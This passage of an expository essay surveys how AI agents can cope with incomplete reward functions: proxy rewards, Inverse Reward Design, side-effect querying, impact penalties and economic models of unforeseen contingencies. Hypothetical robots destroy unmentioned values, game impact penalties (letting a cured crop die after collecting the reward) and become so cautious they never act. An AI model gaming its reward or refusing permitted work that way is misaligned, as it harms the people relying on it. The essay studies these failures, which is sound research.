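Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy raises the person's utility by the same amount. In the pesticide example, such a robot wouldn't spray. But it would have to know which attributes to leave unchanged, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the set is large and unknown.

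The person could instead check on the robot at regular intervals and then give it a new proxy or switch it off. Checks alone guarantee nothing, because the robot might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute between two checks for a tiny gain in its reward. The plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which leaves utility unchanged.

A better guarantee comes from assuming that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to gain more of the ones in its proxy. The person then puts the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. For small enough changes, her gains outweigh her losses. She updates the proxy this way after each step, and can keep gaining until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. This requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and to let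 her change its objective.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if $U$ and $C$ have suitable curvature. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant.

Throughout, the person knows what she cares about and can see how it is changing, but she can't fit it all into one reward function. A farmer who has never thought about bad press couldn't choose the right attributes for the next proxy, although she might switch the robot off after several seasons she was unhappy with.

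### Treating the given reward as evidence

A robot could allow for gaps in its reward by considering which situations its designer had in mind when she wrote it. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through any lava it encounters.

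Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big),$$

so she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment. As before, $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of a path, and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ here says how good she is at designing rewards. There was no lava in $\tilde M$, so every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

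The same reasoning applies on the farm. Suppose a programmer wrote a robot's reward for a district with no newspaper, and the robot now works where spraying leads to bad press 40 per cent of the time. It gives equal probability to weights of −15, 0 and 15 on bad press. Spraying is then worth 3, 9 or 15, with an average of 9, and not spraying is worth 6. If the robot maximizes the average, it sprays, exactly as if bad press didn't matter. Its uncertainty affects its choice only if it plans differently, for instance by choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case is 3 for spraying and 6 for not spraying, so it doesn't spray.

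Worst-case planning has a trap, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The answer can depend on how someone happened to code the features. Suppose the robot's feature is Quiet, which is 1 when there is *no* bad press, and its weight is again −15, 0 or 15:

| Feature | Worst case if it sprays | Worst case if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadPress | $9 - 0.4 \times 15 = 3$ | 6 | Don't spray |
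| Quiet | $9 - 0.6 \times 15 = 0$ | $6 - 15 = -9$ | Spray |

The robot is equally uncertain about the farmer's preferences in both rows, yet it makes opposite choices. Measuring rewards against a reference point fixes this. If not spraying counts as zero whatever the weight, the worst case for spraying is −3 under either coding, and the robot doesn't spray. The researchers tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features in the training environment, and the other available paths. The training average worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the best reference point to vary from case to case.

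The simulated training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot had a feature for lava, the method reliably kept it off the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no such feature and instead received 50 numbers describing each square. A linear reward fitted to samples of the familiar terrain gave arbitrary values to lava. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because other rewards that fitted the familiar terrain equally well gave lava very different values.

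The method did much worse when the robot first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because it had no category for lava and sometimes classified it as the target. So the designer can forget lava only if the robot's input distinguishes it from other terrain. Spraying on a farm with newspapers may look the same in the robot's camera images as spraying on a farm without them.

The robot also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates this as the need for a prior over true rewards that the robot can feasibly update. If a robot represented terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considered only weighted sums of the three, probably none of its candidate rewards would describe what Alice wanted.

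### Asking which side effects are acceptable

A cautious robot may reject a good plan because it doesn't know whether someone would mind. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the robot ask. The robot starts with a list of features that its actions could change and divides them into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it isn't sure about. It leaves the uncertain ones unchanged until it is told otherwise, which may leave it with no plan or only a very inefficient one.

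Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot first discards questions that couldn't affect its plans. It then chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question.

Suppose a farm robot needs to reach a field. Crossing a neighbour's lawn is worth 10, going through a cow pasture and leaving the gate open is worth 8, and taking the road, which it knows to be acceptable, is worth 5. It may ask one question. If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that the lawn is off limits but leaving the gate open would have been fine. It then takes the road for 5 instead of 8, a regret of 3. If it asks about the gate, the worst case is that the gate must stay shut but crossing the lawn would have been fine. It then gets 5 instead of 10, a regret of 5. So it asks about the lawn, which has the smaller worst-case regret,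 and it can make this choice without knowing how likely either answer is.

In 1,500 simulated trials, a robot had to cross a small grid with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. The algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search but took much less time. Its advantage over a quicker greedy method was largest when many carpets were relevant. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has no safe plan at first. The robot tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible.

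All of this depends on which features are on the robot's list. If skylarks nest beside the road and the robot has no feature for them, it treats them as something it may disturb, because the rule of leaving uncertain features alone applies only to features on the list.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers robots that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot can learn from a user's feedback, or the user can change the surroundings, for instance by rolling up the rug. Changing the surroundings works even if the robot never learns what a rug is, but the user has to foresee the problem.

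### Penalizing change in general

A designer who can't list everything that matters could penalize a robot for having a large effect on anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein in which an AI compares the probable state of the world with how it would have been if the AI had never existed, and avoids large differences. They also cite Krakovna and colleagues, who compared several penalties in simple grid worlds. One kind of penalty applies when a robot loses options. If a robot pours pesticide into a pond, it can no longer return to a state with a clean pond, so it incurs the penalty even if the designer never mentioned ponds.

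Each penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious baselines can give the robot bad incentives. If the robot compares the field in August with the field in April, it incurs a penalty because the barley has ripened, so it has a reason to stop the barley from ripening. Comparing the field in August with how it would have been without the robot avoids this problem. But suppose the robot cures a fungus that would have killed the crop. The healthy crop now counts as a large effect, and the robot could reduce its penalty by letting the crop die after collecting the reward for the cure.

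The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty. Spraying looks better than not spraying by 3, so a penalty of 2 won't stop the robot but a penalty of 4 will. Nobody has to say which variables matter, but the robot can only measure changes in the variables included in its description of the world. If that description includes ponds but not newspapers, the robot won't count bad press as a change.

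### What an answer is worth

Asking usually costs something, so the farmer needs to know how much an answer would be worth to her. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that spraying has a hidden cost of 6 on average. If she decides now, spraying is worth $9 - 0.3 \times 6 = 7.2$, which beats 6. If she finds out first, she sprays when there is no hidden cost and doesn't when there is one, for an average of

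$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 6 = 8.1.$$

An answer is therefore worth up to $8.1 - 7.2 = 0.9$ to her this season. This value would peak at 1.5 if the chance of a hidden cost were one half. If she were nearly certain either way, an answer would rarely change what she did.

If she can use the answer every year, it is worth more, but less than 0.9 times the number of years, because she would also learn about the hidden cost by spraying. Suppose the hidden cost, if it exists, is a loss of 15 in 40 per cent of sprayed seasons. The first reward she cannot explain reveals it, after 2.5 sprayed seasons on average. By then she has lost an average of $2.5 \times 3 = 7.5$ compared with not spraying. The chance of a hidden cost is only 0.3, so asking at the start saves her $0.3 \times 7.5 = 2.25$ on average. This assumes that she can stop in time, and the answer would be worth much more if the first surprise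 were a poisoned well.

The calculation uses a hidden cost of 6, a number that a farmer who is unaware of bad press can't supply. Let the hidden cost be $c$ instead, still with a probability of 0.3. If $c$ is below 3, she should spray whatever the answer is, so the answer is worth nothing. If $c$ is between 3 and 10, the answer is worth $0.3c - 0.9$, and if $c$ is above 10, it is worth 2.1. She can't tell which case applies without some idea of what she might be missing.

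### Paying to keep options open

Economists have tried to describe how people prepare for events they can't specify in advance. Suppose a contractor offers the farmer three contracts in April. One commits her to spraying, one commits her to not spraying, and the third lets her decide in June, when she will know whether there is a hidden cost. With the numbers above, the contracts are worth 7.2, 6 and 8.1. She would pay up to 0.9 more for the flexible contract than for the spraying contract, the same amount she would pay to learn in April whether there is a hidden cost.

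Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, works backwards from such choices. Someone who knew what she would want in June would never rank the flexible contract above both of the others. If she does, she must think her preference could go either way. Kreps showed that if a person's ranking of menus meets some weak conditions, she chooses as if a menu $x$ were worth

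$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b, s).$$

Each $s$ is a possible future preference, and $U(b,s)$ is the value of option $b$ under that preference, with the probability of $s$ already included. The formula contains no events such as newspaper articles. The farmer only has to think that by June she might not want to spray, and she doesn't need to know why.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, developed this into a model of unforeseen contingencies. Their first problem was that Kreps's list of future preferences isn't unique. Suppose there are three dishes and someone always prefers a longer menu. She may expect to have one favourite and be indifferent between the other two, or to rank all three strictly. Either expectation can explain her choices.

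Dekel and colleagues add lotteries to the menus to tell such explanations apart. In their example, a menu has dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3, and a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2 is then added. The addition leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first explanation but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. With lotteries included, the set of possible future preferences is essentially unique if each preference obeys expected utility theory. The main condition is that the person doesn't care whether she can also randomize among the options on her menu. Dekel and colleagues also drop Kreps's assumption that an extra option never makes a menu worse, because people sometimes want to avoid temptation.

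Even then, neither model can use the farmer's choices to separate how likely a future preference is from how strong it is (Sadowski, 2013). She might give up 0.9 for flexibility because of a 0.3 chance that not spraying will be better by 3, or because of a 0.1 chance that it will be better by 9.

It is also debatable whether the theory describes unawareness at all. It models a person who can't list what might happen, yet it gives her a complete list of how she might feel about it. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether she really has such a list or only behaves as if she did.

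A farmer who doesn't suspect that her preference could change will pay nothing for the flexible contract, just like a farmer who knows for certain that it won't. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, therefore look at choices in both periods. They give a condition for when someone has completely overlooked a preference that she turns out to have when she chooses. An observer could apply this condition to a farmer who saw no point in flexibility in April and then often chose not to spray in June, but that would be too late to help her decide in April.

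### A value for the unknown

In their work on reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø assumed that people never expect to discover anything. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) drops this assumption and adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the known ones. A farmer with two acts and two known consequences then has nine states instead of four. She can't fully describe five of these, because at least one act leads to something she can't name.

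In the version of the theory most relevant here, she has a probability for each of these states and a utility for the unknown consequence. A low utility expresses fear of the unknown, and a high one excitement. The paper's example is a choice between two sea routes from Spain to India. The familiar route around Africa can end only in arrival or shipwreck, but sailing west might lead to something nobody has thought of. A captain who fears the unknown has an extra reason to take the familiar route.

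Suppose the farmer thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that spraying leads to something she has never imagined, while not spraying holds no surprises. If $u$ is her utility for the unknown, spraying is worth

$$0.95 \times 9 + 0.05\,u,$$

which is more than 6 as long as $u$ is above −51. She can now make a decision without knowing about bad press. But she still had to choose $u$, and the theory doesn't say what it should be. Karni and Vierø show how an observer could infer her probabilities and her $u$ from her choices, if those choices satisfy their axioms. Someone who would refuse to spray at these odds reveals a $u$ below −51, and may be far too timid or not timid enough.

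The farmer also has only one $u$ for everything she can't imagine, whether it turns out to be a rude letter or a poisoned river. And the theory assumes she will recognize a new consequence when it happens. Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled afterwards, so she can bet on an unknown consequence only in states where she would discover one. But if a good yield with bad press looks to her like any other good yield, she might never know the unlikely event had occurred.

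After a discovery, the farmer may expect more surprises or fewer, and the theory allows the total probability of the unknown to rise or fall accordingly. A sailor who finds a new island has fewer left to find, but the discovery of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. Reverse Bayesianism still applies separately to the states she could already describe fully and to those she could describe only in part. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods.

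### Whether such caution forbids everything

Almost any action could affect something the agent has never thought of, so an agent that takes this seriously may never act. Several of the methods above come close to this. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model switches the robot off immediately, and Zhang and colleagues' robot may find that it has no permitted plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

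One reply is that doing nothing has unknown effects too. If the farmer doesn't spray, insects from her fields might do some harm that she has never considered. If the unknown is equally likely whether she sprays or not, it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, and she can ignore it. Only the difference matters. Suppose the chance of a surprise is 5 per cent if she sprays and 1 per cent if she doesn't. Spraying is then better if

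$$0.95 \times 9 + 0.05\,u > 0.99 \times 6 + 0.01\,u,$$

which holds for any $u$ above about −65. So she can be wary of the unknown and still act, as long as the expected benefit is large enough. If she fears the unknown enough to set $u$ at −1,000, however, a difference of a third of a percentage point is enough to stop her. She would then do only what she has always done, and she would have to trust that her old habits are safer than they look.

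This reply doesn't work in worst-case reasoning without further assumptions, because the worst imaginable outcome of doing nothing may be just as bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that never destroys anything for no gain. This rules out the disasters that forced the person to switch the robot off, and leaves those in which the robot gives up something valuable for something its reward counts. A clumsy robot wouldn't meet this assumption, so whether a real robot does is an empirical question.

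Asking the designer questions can also let an agent be less cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be essential for this reason. A single answer about the lawn, for example, lets the farm robot take a much better route. A robot that can't ask a useful question can still follow orders it doesn't understand, which is often the better policy when features are missing.

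Finally, an agent can try an action on a small scale first. The farmer might spray one field in ten and wait a year before spraying the rest. If the harm grows in proportion to the area and appears within the year, she risks only a tenth of it. But the local newspaper may be as likely to cover one sprayed field as ten, and if pesticide takes twenty years to reach the well, a year without trouble is almost no evidence that the well is safe.
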